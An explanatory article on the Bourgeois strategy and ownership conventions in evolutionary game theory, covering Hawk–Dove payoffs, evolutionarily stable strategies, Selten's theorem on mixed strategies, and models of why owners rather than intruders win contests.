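# Ownership conventions and the Bourgeois strategy in evolutionary game theory

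## Contests over a possession and the strategy that respects owners

The Bourgeois strategy is a rule for contests over a resource such as a territory or a mate. An individual following it fights to keep a resource it already holds and gives way when another individual holds the resource. The rule comes from evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematical biology that studies behaviour whose success depends on what others do. The players need not reason, because behaviour that leads to more offspring spreads. The British biologist John Maynard Smith named the strategy, and biologists have since used it to explain why so many animals leave a territory holder alone. Economists and philosophers have also treated it as a possible origin of private property.

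The Bourgeois strategy, under which owners fight and newcomers give way, can persist without enforcement or agreement because anyone who breaks the rule in a population that follows it does worse. The reverse rule, under which owners give way and newcomers fight, can persist for the same reason, yet almost no animals follow it. Both results come from a simple calculation that starts with a contest in which neither side is the owner.

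### Hawks and Doves

Two individuals meet over a resource worth V. The unit is fitness, meaning the change in the number of offspring an individual can expect. Each of them behaves in one of two ways. A Hawk escalates, and fights on until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove makes a show of fighting but retreats as soon as the opponent escalates. Losing an escalated fight costs C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives the payoffs in their usual form:

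| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **A Hawk earns** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **A Dove earns** | 0 | V/2 |

Two Hawks are equally strong, so each has an even chance of gaining V and an even chance of losing C. A Hawk that meets a Dove gains V. Two Doves share the resource or settle the contest by display with even chances, so each expects V/2 either way. The Dove's payoff of zero against a Hawk is only a baseline, since an animal that retreats keeps whatever prospects it has elsewhere. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976), the founding paper on owners and intruders, is concerned with differences between payoffs, not their absolute size.

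If the value of the prize, V, is greater than the loss from injury, C, a Hawk does better than a Dove against either opponent, and everyone ends up fighting. The theory of ownership concerns the case where C is larger than V, in which each type does better than the other while it is rare. A lone Hawk among Doves gets V at every meeting, while the Doves average V/2. A lone Dove among Hawks gets nothing, but the Hawks average (V − C)/2, which is negative.

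### What makes a strategy stable

To say where such a population comes to rest, biologists use the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade. Write E(S, T) for the average payoff to a player of S who meets a player of T. Then S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, one of these holds:

1. E(S, S) > E(T, S), or
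2. E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

While T is rare, nearly every opponent is an S, so how well S and T each do against S usually decides which does better overall. If they do equally well against S, the rare meetings with T break the tie. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, explained that a mutant that does no worse than the residents can still become common by chance, and then how well it does against its own kind begins to matter. The requirement that no mutant do better against S is the Nash equilibrium of economics (a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone), as Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology*; biologists added the tie-breaker.

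Maynard Smith and Parker pointed out that a strategy is evolutionarily stable only against a stated list of alternatives. Adding a new strategy to the list may make an old ESS unstable, as happens below.

When C is greater than V, neither Hawk nor Dove is an ESS. If a share p of the population plays Hawk, a Hawk's average payoff is p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V and a Dove's is (1 − p)V/2. The two are equal when V − pC = 0, so the population balances at p = V/C, a share that falls as injury becomes more serious.

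The balance is also stable. Let I be the strategy "play Hawk with probability V/C", and let J play Hawk with some other probability q. Against I, Hawk and Dove earn the same, so J ties with I, and stability depends on the second condition, E(I, J) > E(J, J). The difference E(I, J) − E(J, J) equals (C/2)(V/C − q)², which is positive for every q other than V/C. Maynard Smith and Parker note that a population can have this mix either because some individuals always play Hawk and the rest always play Dove, or because every individual varies its behaviour from one contest to the next.

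If the resource is worth V = 2 and losing a fight costs C = 4, two Hawks average −1 each, a Hawk earns 2 against a Dove, which gets nothing, and two Doves average 1 each. At equilibrium, half the population plays Hawk and everyone averages 0.5. They would average 1 if all played Dove, so fighting halves the average payoff, but no individual can improve its own payoff by switching to Dove alone.

### Adding an owner and an intruder

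Suppose that one contestant was there first and both can see this, but the resource is still worth V to either of them and each is still equally likely to win a fight. This difference between the contestants is a role asymmetry, and it lets a player do one thing as owner and another as intruder. There are now four pure strategies, for which *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state* (2019) uses the names from Maynard Smith's 1982 book. Hawk and Dove ignore the role, Bourgeois plays Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder, and anti-Bourgeois does the reverse.

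The standard assumption, according to *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*, is that each individual is the owner in half its contests. If some individuals were nearly always intruders, they would do very badly under the rule, and the averages below would not describe them.

Keep V = 2 and C = 4, and put one individual of each type into a population of Bourgeois players.

- **Bourgeois.** As owner it plays Hawk, the intruder backs off, and it keeps 2. As intruder it backs off and gets 0. The average is 1.
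- **Hawk.** As owner it also keeps 2. As intruder it attacks an owner who fights back, and earns −1. The average is 0.5.
- **Dove.** As owner it faces an intruder who plays Dove too, and earns 1. As intruder it gets 0. The average is 0.5.
- **Anti-Bourgeois.** As owner it earns 1 in the same way as the Dove. As intruder it walks into a fight and earns −1. The average is 0.

When C exceeds V, Bourgeois does strictly better against a Bourgeois opponent than each of the other strategies does, so the first condition is enough to make it an ESS. Against that opponent, Bourgeois earns V/2, Hawk (3V − C)/4, Dove V/4 and anti-Bourgeois (2V − C)/4. Dove and anti-Bourgeois always earn less than V/2, while Hawk earns less only when C exceeds V. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland give the same threshold, with Bourgeois stable if V is below C and Hawk taking over if V is above C.

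Bourgeois's advantage hardly depends on the particular payoffs. In a worked example from the College of the Holy Cross, the prize is worth 50, and two Doves that meet each get 15 instead of 25 because of the time they spend displaying. In a population of Bourgeois players, Bourgeois still has the highest payoff at 25, compared with 12.5 for Hawk and 7.5 for Dove.

When everyone plays Bourgeois, the average payoff is back to 1, as high as in a population of Doves, but a Hawk can no longer exploit the population. The old half-and-half mix of Hawk and Dove is no longer stable, because Bourgeois can invade it. A Bourgeois newcomer does as well as anyone against the mix, averaging 0.5, but against another Bourgeois player it averages 1, while a mixer averages only 0.5. Later theory extends this instability to every strategy that leaves something to chance within a role.

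All of this works equally well backwards. In a population of anti-Bourgeois players, the intruder attacks, the owner leaves, and nobody gets hurt. The full set of averages shows the match:

| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average among Bourgeois | Average among anti-Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | Hawk | Dove | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-Bourgeois | Dove | Hawk | 0 | 1 |
| Hawk | Hawk | Hawk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
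| Dove | Dove | Dove | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Swapping the labels "owner" and "intruder" swaps the two columns of averages. The payoffs don't depend on which player is called the owner, so any argument from them for respecting owners equally supports robbing them. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* calls the reverse rule the "anti-private-property equilibrium". Other writers call it X or the paradoxical strategy.

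The "war of attrition", in which nobody can injure anybody and the contestant who keeps displaying longer wins, shares this feature with Hawk–Dove. Maynard Smith and Parker report that it too has two stable rules, each of which has the animal in one role persist for a long time and the animal in the other leave at once. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, add that either rule is stable only if a real fight would be damaging enough, even though such fights normally never take place in a settled population.

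### Arbitrary cues and conventions

Ownership in this model is an uncorrelated asymmetry, a difference in role that is unrelated to who would win a fight or who values the resource more. A correlated asymmetry is related to one of these. For example, the owner may have more to lose because it has built a nest or learned the terrain. It may also have greater resource-holding power (RHP), the ability to win an escalated fight, which depends on size, weapons and sometimes a better position.

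Maynard Smith and Parker declined to give an example of a perfectly uncorrelated asymmetry because they doubted that one exists. They studied the case to answer the objection that owners and intruders differ too little to explain why intruders give up so easily. That objection fails if a cue with no bearing on the fight can settle it. They claimed only that such differences need not exist, without denying that they do.

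A rule that rests on a cue of this kind is a convention, a pattern that people or animals follow because others do, though a different pattern would have worked as well. Driving on the left is the usual human example. Game theorists use a more exact concept, the correlated equilibrium, in which players condition their moves on a signal and none gains by ignoring it. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018) illustrates it with a coin toss in which one player plays Hawk on heads and the other on tails. With V = 2 and C = 4, the player assigned Dove gets 0 and would get −1 by fighting, while the player assigned Hawk gets 2 and would get 1 by holding back, so both follow the coin. Ownership can serve as the signal instead. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, made the same comparison when he looked back on his work with Parker: "It is almost as if animals could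 toss a coin".

### Where the theory came from

The original puzzle was why animals hold back in fights, and it did not involve ownership. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer crash antlers but hold off when a rival turns and exposes its flank. The accepted explanation was that all-out fighting would harm the species. In 1968 George Price, who was not primarily a biologist, sent the journal *Nature* a long manuscript that explained such restraint with game theory. According to Leimar and McNamara, Maynard Smith reviewed the manuscript and admired it, but the journal rejected it for its length. In 1972 Maynard Smith published an essay that credited Price with the idea and described him as "better at having ideas than at publishing them" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*).

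Their joint paper followed in 1973. It introduced the term ESS. Later writers often credit it with the Hawk–Dove game too, an error that Leimar and McNamara correct. Maynard Smith and Price ran a computer simulation of contests made up of many moves, with five strategies: Mouse, Hawk, Bully, Retaliator and Prober-Retaliator. The payoff was 60 for a win and −100 for a serious injury. Over 2,000 contests for each pairing, a Hawk averaged −19.5 against other Hawks, while a Mouse, which runs at the first sign of danger, averaged 19.5 against Hawks. They concluded that Retaliator, which fights dangerously only in reply, was stable, but other researchers soon questioned the figures behind that conclusion. The simulation had no Dove and no owner, and all the contestants were equally good fighters.

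Geoffrey Parker, a zoologist at Liverpool, brought ownership into the theory. Maynard Smith recalled in 1989 that after his paper with Price came out, he learned that Parker's dung flies behaved as it predicted, and got in touch. In their 1976 paper, Maynard Smith and Parker used the two-by-two table of escalation and display (with D for the cost of injury, where later authors write C) and showed that a visible asymmetry produces two stable rules. They did not use the word "Bourgeois", and they used "paradoxical" more narrowly than later authors, for rules under which the weaker contestant, or the one with less to gain, wins. Maynard Smith's book *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (1982) became the standard source for the owner–intruder game.

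### Possession, ownership and property

People mix up possession, ownership and property in everyday speech. Possession is physical control of a thing. Ownership is possession that others respect. Property is ownership backed by third parties or institutions, such as courts.

On these definitions, the "owner" in the game starts out as only a possessor, the player who arrived first. In a Bourgeois population the possessor becomes an owner because everyone else keeps away, whereas in an anti-Bourgeois population the possessor loses the possession to the next arrival and never becomes an owner. Neither population has property, because the game has only two players and so no third party to take a side.

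The literature uses the word "property" more loosely. *Privatization and property in biology* counts territories, nests, food stores and guarded mates as property, even though no institution is involved. Economists usually mean something that the law assigns and enforces. In *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights*, Eswaran and Neary try to connect the two meanings by arguing that legal doctrines such as first possession codify a sense of ownership that people had already evolved. They may be right about the sense of ownership, but explaining courts would take a further step. "Territory" is narrower than any of these uses of "property" because it leaves out cases such as a male insect that guards his mate but holds no ground.

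The arithmetic doesn't answer the main question of why owners win rather than intruders. In 1989 Maynard Smith still held that any extra value the resource has for its owner usually doesn't matter, because ownership would settle the contest anyway. Leimar and McNamara (2023) think owners win mainly because they fight better or want the resource more. If they are right, much of what looks like respect for ownership in nature is something else, and it is unclear how often animals or people follow the convention for its own sake.

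A newer question is whether artificial agents would come to respect each other's possessions through the same process. One difficulty is that agents that learned separately would have to arrive at the same convention, and the payoffs in the table give them no reason to pick one over the other. When a Bourgeois player meets an anti-Bourgeois player, they fight whenever the Bourgeois player is the owner, and each averages 0, whereas either would average 1 against its own kind.

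## Why stable strategies in owner–intruder contests are never mixed

In the stable mix of the Hawk–Dove game without owners, each player escalates with probability V/C. Both therefore escalate in (V/C)² of contests, or a quarter of them when V = 2 and C = 4. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, remarks that escalated fights are less common in reality than the model predicts, and he introduces roles to explain why.

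Bourgeois can invade that mix, which is one case of a much more general result. The German economist Reinhard Selten proved that when opponents always have different roles, no mixed strategy (one that leaves the choice to chance) is evolutionarily stable. In a stable population, therefore, every owner responds to a challenge as other owners do, and every intruder as other intruders do. Selten circulated the result as a working paper in 1978 and published it in 1980 as *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*.

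### Selten's theorem and its proof

The theorem requires that two opponents never hold the same role and that each knows its own. Maynard Smith likewise assumes in *Asymmetric games*, the chapter on ownership in his 1982 book, that every contest pairs one animal in each role and that both know their roles. Selten's version is slightly more general because it allows an animal to have incomplete information about its opponent's role. The roles may differ in strength or only in name.

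The proof depends on the tie-breaker in the definition of an ESS. If a mutant does as well against the resident strategy as the resident does against itself, the resident must do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. Suppose a strategy S is an ESS, and a player using S chooses between Hawk and Dove at random when it is the owner.

1. Against an intruder who plays S, Hawk and Dove must earn the owner the same. If one earned more, a mutant that always chose it would beat S.
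2. Take a mutant T that always plays Hawk as owner and copies S as intruder. Against S, it earns exactly what S earns in both roles, so the two tie.
3. Now let the opponent be a T. As owners, S and T face an intruder who behaves just like S, so Hawk and Dove still earn the same. As intruders, S and T behave identically, so they earn the same whatever the owner does.
4. S therefore does no better than T against T. The tie-breaker fails, and S is not an ESS after all.

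The same argument with the roles swapped rules out an intruder who randomises. The proof works because T differs from S only when it is the owner, and an owner never meets another owner. In a contest without roles, a mix is stable because mutants that escalate too often do badly against each other. A mutant that escalates too often only as owner avoids this disadvantage, because any mutant it meets is then an intruder.

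Geritz proves the stronger result that a strategy for a contest with two roles is an ESS exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any change of behaviour in either role makes the player worse off. A player who randomises is indifferent between two actions, so a mixed strategy cannot meet this condition. *Asymmetric games (bimatrix games)*, a short teaching note from Helsinki, defines an ESS by strict preference, and the theorem then follows in a few lines. Geritz's longer proof is still useful because it derives the same result from the usual definition, which includes a tie-breaker.

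### The calculation in Hawk–Dove

Let owners escalate with probability p and intruders with probability q. Playing Hawk instead of Dove changes an owner's expected payoff by (V − qC)/2, so an owner gains by escalating exactly when q is below V/C. Likewise, an intruder gains by escalating exactly when p is below V/C.

If p and q both equal V/C, nobody gains by changing, so this point is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not evolutionarily stable. A mutant that escalates with probability V/C + a as owner and V/C + b as intruder does as well against residents as they do against each other. Against another mutant, its payoff minus a resident's is −abC/2. This difference is negative if a and b have the same sign and zero if either is zero. If they have opposite signs, it is positive and the mutant can invade.

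With V = 2 and C = 4, residents escalate half the time in each role, and three small departures from this give the following payoffs:

| Mutant's chance of escalating as owner | As intruder | Mutant against mutant | Resident against mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

A mutant that is more aggressive in both roles does worse than the residents, just as it would in a game without roles. A mutant that changes only its behavior as owner, like the one in Selten's proof, does exactly as well as the residents, so it can become more common by chance. A mutant that is bolder as owner and more timid as intruder does better than the residents. So does one that is more timid as owner and bolder as intruder, because the formula depends only on the product of a and b.

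Some theorists use a weaker standard, neutral stability, which a strategy meets if mutants can do as well as it does but never better. Bhaskar (1995), in *On the generic stability of mixed strategies in asymmetric contests*, found that mixed strategies in contests with roles meet this standard only in rare cases. Hawk–Dove is not one of them, because some mutants do better than its mixed strategy.

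### Where populations end up

The same payoffs determine how a population changes over time. Treat p and q as the shares of owners and intruders that escalate, and suppose that the more successful behaviour spreads in proportion to its advantage. Apart from a constant that sets the speed, the equations are:

- rate of change of p = p(1 − p)(V − qC)/2
- rate of change of q = q(1 − q)(V − pC)/2

Near the point where p and q both equal V/C, the average of p and q moves back towards V/C, but any gap between them widens. If owners escalate slightly more than intruders, intruders do better by not escalating, so they escalate less often. Owners then gain more by escalating, so they do it more often and the gap grows. The point is therefore a saddle, which the population approaches from some directions and leaves in others.

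If owners initially escalate more often than intruders, the population evolves to Bourgeois, where every owner escalates and no intruder does. If intruders initially escalate more often, it evolves to anti-Bourgeois, where the roles are reversed. The population returns to the mixed equilibrium only if the two rates are exactly equal, and even a slight difference between them sends it to Bourgeois or anti-Bourgeois.

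Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), in *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games*, modelled a single population in which an individual may be owner at one time and intruder at another. Much of the earlier work had put the two roles in separate populations, which suits predators and prey better than owners and intruders. They tracked the shares of all four pure strategies and found a line of mixed equilibria, all of them saddles. Apart from exceptional starting points, all populations went to one of the two corners. The theorem's conclusion therefore also holds when each individual follows a fixed rule and only the population is mixed.

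They also added genetic recombination, the shuffling of genes between generations, with one gene for behaviour as owner and another for behaviour as intruder. Recombination breaks up any association between the two genes, and the model reduces to the two equations above. When they applied the model to fights between spiders, they let the owner and the intruder value the territory differently and have unequal chances of winning. Both corners remained stable as long as each side, on average, lost more than it gained from an escalated fight.

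### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not favour Bourgeois over anti-Bourgeois. Both are strict equilibria, and in the equations above only the starting point determines which one is reached. Random mistakes can reduce the influence of the starting point. *Memory Retrieval and Harshness of Conflict in the Hawk-Dove Game* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2021) models two populations whose members respond to a sample of remembered moves and occasionally err. Over a very long time, errors move the populations back and forth between the two equilibria, and the populations spend most of their time at the one that takes fewer errors to reach.

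At that corner, the population with the larger samples plays Hawk when C is more than 2V, and the population with the smaller samples plays Hawk when C is between V and 2V. If both populations use samples of the same size and face the same payoffs, neither corner has the advantage. Owners and intruders are often the same animals at different times, so there is no obvious reason for their samples to differ, and the model does little to explain why owners win.

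The theorem also does not guarantee that an ESS exists. Geritz notes that the owner–intruder game has none when V equals C. Other contests with two roles have none over a wide range of payoffs. Gaunersdorfer and colleagues analyse Richard Dawkins's example of hypothetical birds in which females may insist on a long courtship and males may desert. Whichever pair of behaviours is common, one sex would do better by changing, so the population can cycle without settling on one behaviour for each sex.

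*Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* connects Selten's model to correlated equilibrium by treating an animal's role as the signal. When roles do not affect payoffs, the patterns of play that ESSs produce are exactly the symmetric correlated equilibria in which a player who disregards the signal does strictly worse. Such a signal need not prevent every fight, so a pure strategy may also lead to fights.

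Suppose there are three roles, A, B and C, and an animal knows its own role but not its opponent's. A meets B in 20% of contests, A meets C in 40%, and B meets C in 40%. Animals in roles A and B always play Hawk, and those in role C always play Dove. The prize still adds 2 to an animal's payoff, and injury still subtracts 4. An animal in role A or B faces another Hawk only a third of the time, so its best choice is Hawk, while an animal in role C always faces a Hawk, so its best choice is Dove. This pure strategy is an ESS, but A and B still fight whenever they meet, which is in one contest in five. The owner–intruder game has no such fights at either ESS because, with only two roles, each animal can infer its opponent's role from its own.

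The proof fails if two opponents can hold the same role, as when two animals reach an empty site at the same moment and neither is the owner. A mutant that is more aggressive in this situation does meet others like itself, so playing Hawk with probability V/C can be stable there, even if a strict rule governs contests between owners and intruders. The proof also fails if animals mistake their roles, and biologists have used models of such confusion to explain why owners win. Finally, the proof assumes fixed payoffs. If the value of a territory depends on how the rest of the population behaves, models can lead to partial respect, in which owners always defend and intruders challenge only some of the time.

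### Whether noise can preserve a mixed strategy

Selten's theorem seems to conflict with an older argument by the economist John Harsanyi. In 1973 Harsanyi showed that a mixed equilibrium is close to a pure equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which each player's payoffs vary a little for reasons that others cannot see. For example, hungry animals might always fight and well-fed ones always retreat. An observer who didn't know how hungry they were would think they fought at random, at a rate close to V/C. But each animal would strictly prefer what it was doing, which would make its strategy stable.

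Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Evolution and mixed strategies*, reconciled the two results by considering how many mutants it takes to displace the residents, a threshold known as the invasion barrier. The barrier around a nearly mixed equilibrium is high when variation in payoffs matters a good deal and animals identify their roles poorly. It is low when payoffs hardly vary and roles are clear. A companion paper of the same year in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* has the question as its title: *Can Mixed Strategies Be Stable in Asymmetric Games?*

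A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of noise combine. With V = 2 and C = 4, a Bourgeois mutant's only advantage over a mixer is that it earns 0.5 more against another Bourgeois mutant. Suppose that following its role lowers the mutant's payoff by 0.01 per contest because it must sometimes fight when it is well fed. The mutants then do better than mixers only if they make up more than 2% of the population.

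If every animal also misjudges its own role four times in ten, the mutants behave almost the same way whether they are owners or intruders, and their advantage against each other drops from 0.5 to 0.02. They would have to make up more than half the population to spread. Binmore and Samuelson conclude in *Evolution and mixed strategies* that when the return from exploiting roles is small, players will ignore roles and something close to the mix can persist.

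This makes Selten's theorem less reliable as a prediction when roles are hard to read, but it does not overturn the theorem, which concerns arbitrarily rare mutants in a game without such noise. Geritz thinks that both sides can usually tell who owns a territory, though they may find it harder to compare strength or age. If he is right, the barrier around the mix is low in territorial contests, and chance should eventually carry a population over it. Going back would be harder, because in Geritz's calculation a population that already follows roles can withstand an identification cost of up to V/4 or (C − V)/4 per contest, whichever is smaller. With the same V and C, this limit is 0.5, half of what each animal would otherwise gain.

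Mixing can also survive among people who learn from a few observations. In *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023), Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber give the example of buyers and sellers bargaining over houses. Newcomers look at a few past moves by the other side and choose the best reply to what they saw.

Suppose that nearly all buyers play Hawk, nearly all sellers play Dove, and V/C is 0.1. A new seller who looks at only one buyer and happens to see a rare Dove will play Hawk. A new buyer who looks at five sellers and sees one Hawk will play Dove, because one in five is above V/C. Each mistake makes the other more common. When V/C is this low, both corners (all buyers play Hawk and all sellers play Dove, or the reverse) are unstable if the share of people who look at one opponent times the average sample size exceeds 1. If half look at one opponent and half look at five,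 the product is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the market leaves the corner and bargaining keeps failing.

An earlier version, *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (2021), found that a small minority with poor information could keep the mix stable if V/C was far from one half. The result depends on differences between people. If everyone uses samples of the same size, and that size is at least two, the populations go to a corner from almost any starting point. When Arigapudi and colleagues instead simulated people who all made random errors at the same rate, the mix stayed stable only at implausibly high error rates. In their model, buyers and sellers belong to separate populations, whereas an animal may own a territory one day and intrude on another the next. The result therefore applies more directly to bargaining between fixed groups than to territory.

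## Why owners win and not intruders

The basic game treats owners and intruders alike, so any explanation of why owners win has to add a difference between the roles. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* gives three candidates: owners may value the property more, one side may find it easier to contest, or people may have an endowment effect (the tendency to demand more to give up an object than they would pay for it). Theorists have also tried differences that don't make the owner stronger or more eager to win, such as losses when property changes hands, mistakes about who the owner is, and the number of rivals. All of these can favour owners, but most leave the reverse rule, in which intruders win, stable in some conditions.

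### Owners who fight better or value the prize more

Suppose an owner wins a fight with probability h. In an anti-Bourgeois population, an owner that refuses to leave has to fight, and gets hV − (1 − h)C on average. An owner that leaves gets nothing, so the anti-Bourgeois rule is stable as long as this average is negative. With V = 2 and C = 4, it is stable until owners win two thirds of fights. If fights are even, it is stable until owners value the territory at 4, twice what it is worth to intruders. Beyond either limit, Bourgeois is the only stable convention.

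A smaller advantage matters when no convention exists yet. If owners win 60% of fights, they gain by escalating when fewer than 71% of intruders escalate, whereas intruders gain only when fewer than 38% of owners do. A population in which half the animals in each role escalate therefore evolves to Bourgeois. Any advantage to owners is enough from that starting point, but a population that already follows the reverse rule keeps following it.

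Owners could have an advantage simply because stronger animals tend to win the fights for sites. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, trace this idea to a 1974 paper by Parker and also cite Leimar and Enquist (1984). If half of all animals are strong, the strong always beat the weak, and pairs fight over empty sites, then after one round three quarters of the winners are strong, compared with a quarter of the losers. If losers then challenge winners at random, owners win 75% of fights, which is already more than the two thirds needed to rule out anti-Bourgeois.

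This sorting happens only if animals fight, though. Under the anti-Bourgeois rule, sites change hands peacefully, so strong animals are no more common among owners than among intruders, and h stays at one half. Parker's idea can explain how respect for owners arises in a population of fighters, but not how a population would abandon the anti-Bourgeois rule.

Differences in strength may also have only a modest effect on respect for ownership. In one case that Kokko and colleagues calculated, 94% of owners were strong, compared with 48% of floaters (individuals without a territory). Intruders challenged owners in about 23% of encounters, down from about 40% when everyone fought equally well, so they left owners unchallenged in most encounters even without differences in strength.

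### The cost of endless swapping

Maynard Smith himself attributed the absence of the reverse rule to "infinite regress". If owners always gave way, each displaced owner would displace another, and animals would move too often to have time to breed. An anti-Bourgeois population would therefore do badly, but it could still be stable, because a lone owner that stands its ground has to fight every newcomer.

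Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2014), in *Bourgeois versus anti-Bourgeois*, tested the infinite-regress argument with a repeated Hawk–Dove game in which the same two individuals meet again after each round with a fixed probability w. Losing a fight lowers an individual's payoff, and so does taking a site or giving one up. Bourgeois can become the only stable convention when w is above thresholds set by the payoff losses from taking and giving up a site. But when fighting lowers payoffs only slightly, repetition can make anti-Bourgeois stable where only Hawk would be stable without it. They concluded that infinite regress can help Bourgeois but is "no panacea".

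A simplified example with invented numbers shows how repetition can do both. Suppose that whoever holds the site when the meetings end collects V = 2, and that taking a site and giving one up each cost 0.1. If w is 0.95, each round has only a 5% chance of being the last, so holding the site for one round is worth 0.1 to an intruder. That doesn't cover the cost of taking the site plus the likely cost of handing it back next time. Intruders therefore do better to leave owners alone, and the reverse rule collapses. This happens once w exceeds about 0.90, which means roughly ten meetings on average. If changing hands cost nothing, the reverse rule would survive however often the two met.

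Now let w be 0.5 and the cost of losing a fight be only 1. In a single contest both sides would fight, because a fight is worth 0.5 on average. In the repeated game with an anti-Bourgeois population, an owner that fights off an intruder may be attacked again in the next round, whereas an owner that leaves may be the attacker next time. The owner therefore loses about 0.12 on average by fighting, so it leaves. Anti-Bourgeois survives because winning is worth so little under it. Bourgeois is not stable with these numbers. Under that rule a single victory secures the site for good, so intruders would fight for it.

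The calculation so far treats respect for ownership as all or nothing, but an extension of the model allows partial respect in populations that mix Hawk and Bourgeois players. If a Hawk intrudes on a Bourgeois owner and w is 0.9, the two meet ten times on average but fight fewer than two times, because the Bourgeois player defers once it has lost the site. A Hawk that takes a site from another Hawk must keep fighting for it, so Hawks do worse as they become common. Selten's theorem does not rule out this mixture, because the result of one round decides who is the owner in the next. As w and the cost of fighting rise together, a population can move from no respect for owners to any degree of respect.

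Mesterton-Gibbons published an earlier repeated game in 1992 that was much less favourable to owners. In this game, animals need a site to reproduce, they meet a new opponent each time, and what they do in one contest affects whether they are owner or intruder in the next. Dove is never an ESS, but Hawk, Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois can each be the only ESS, or two or all three can be stable at once, depending on the chance of another round, the scarcity of sites, the costs of fighting and the owner's advantage in a fight.

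Hawk does well when sites are scarce, fights do little harm and another round is unlikely. When conditions favour peace and owners have little or no advantage in a fight, the ESS is anti-Bourgeois, in which owners give way to intruders. Bourgeois replaces it only if owners are likely enough to win fights, and they need a larger advantage when sites are scarcer. Repetition alone therefore favours intruders over owners in this game. This is plausibly because an owner that gives way under anti-Bourgeois can take the next site it finds, while an intruder that respects owners has to wait for an empty one.

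### Mistaking oneself for the owner

Both repeated games assume that animals know which of them is the owner. In nature, an intruder may settle in while the owner is away, and when the owner returns, both may behave as owners. Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014), in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, found that this confusion can widen the range of conditions in which Bourgeois is stable, even in a single contest.

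Confusion about who owns a site can make one convention stable and the other unstable. Suppose that V = 2, one intruder in ten believes it is the owner, and real owners always know they are owners. In an anti-Bourgeois population, a confused intruder follows the rule for owners and plays Dove. A mutant that fights whenever it believes it is the owner therefore sometimes gets the site without a fight. Anti-Bourgeois can keep this mutant out only if the cost of losing, C, is above about 2.44. Bourgeois only needs C to be above 2, so it is the only stable convention of the two when C is between 2 and about 2.44.

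However, confusion helps owners only when mistakes are fairly rare and C is moderate. In a Bourgeois population, confused intruders attack real owners, who fight back. If C is above 11 in the same example, an animal that believes it is the owner does better to back down, because there is a one in eleven chance that it is really an intruder. Only the reverse rule is then stable. When C is 4, neither convention is stable once more than a third of intruders are confused.

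*The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* models a repeated game in which animals search for sites, fight and get injured. An uninjured animal that holds a site at the end gets the full payoff, an injured one gets less, and an animal without a site gets nothing. When intruders occasionally make mistakes, Bourgeois can evolve in cases where it previously required owners to be more likely to win fights. This removes the main obstacle in the 1992 model, but Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues think such mistakes do not fully explain why the reverse rule is so rare.

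In these models, intruders can mistake themselves for owners, but owners do not mistake themselves for intruders. That is a reasonable assumption about an animal returning to its own nest or burrow. But the models take this difference between the roles as given, and it is what allows them to produce different results for the two conventions.

### Errors, learning and a hidden advantage

Morrell and Kokko modelled a different kind of error, mistakes in deciding whether to fight. In their 2003 model of how animals form territories, these mistakes led to respect for owners. Respect for owners also emerged in their 2005 model, where an animal's response to a draw is physiologically linked to its response to a defeat. The animals in these models have no built-in rule to respect whoever arrived first, so both models seem to derive the convention from simpler behaviour.

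Kokko and colleagues argued in 2006 that this appearance is misleading. In the 2003 model, errors make the results of fights correlate with true fighting ability, and the physiological link in the 2005 model has a similar effect. Mesterton-Gibbons's 1992 game sets the owner's chance of winning above one half. All three models therefore assume from the start that owners are more likely to win. The criticism is more credible because Kokko and Morrell were criticising their own earlier work.

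If the criticism is right, these models show how an advantage in fighting turns into respect for owners, but not that a pure convention would favour owners. Mesterton-Gibbons had likewise concluded from his own model that ownership as a pure convention could not explain why owners win. Kokko and colleagues disagreed, and proposed instead that the value of a territory and the number of rivals change with how much animals fight.

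The two models from 2014 largely escape the objection. The game of infinite regress needs only that taking and relinquishing a site lower fitness for either player. It can still favour Bourgeois, because sites change hands under the reverse rule but not under Bourgeois. The model of confusion does not need owners to win more fights either, although it needs the one-way mistake. Any model has to assume some difference, and the loss of fitness when a site changes hands looks like the least contrived, because animals plausibly lose time and energy when they move, whether or not owners fight better.

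### One possessor and many rivals

Everything so far concerns two contestants, but several people may want an object that only one of them has. *Informal property rights as stable conventions in hawk-dove games with many players* (Wood, 2015) studies contests in which some players share a label that has no effect on payoffs. If fighting does a lot of damage, the long-run convention favours the smaller group, and its members are the ones who fight. If fighting does little damage, the convention favours the larger group. Since an object has only one possessor, the convention favours the possessor when fighting is very damaging.

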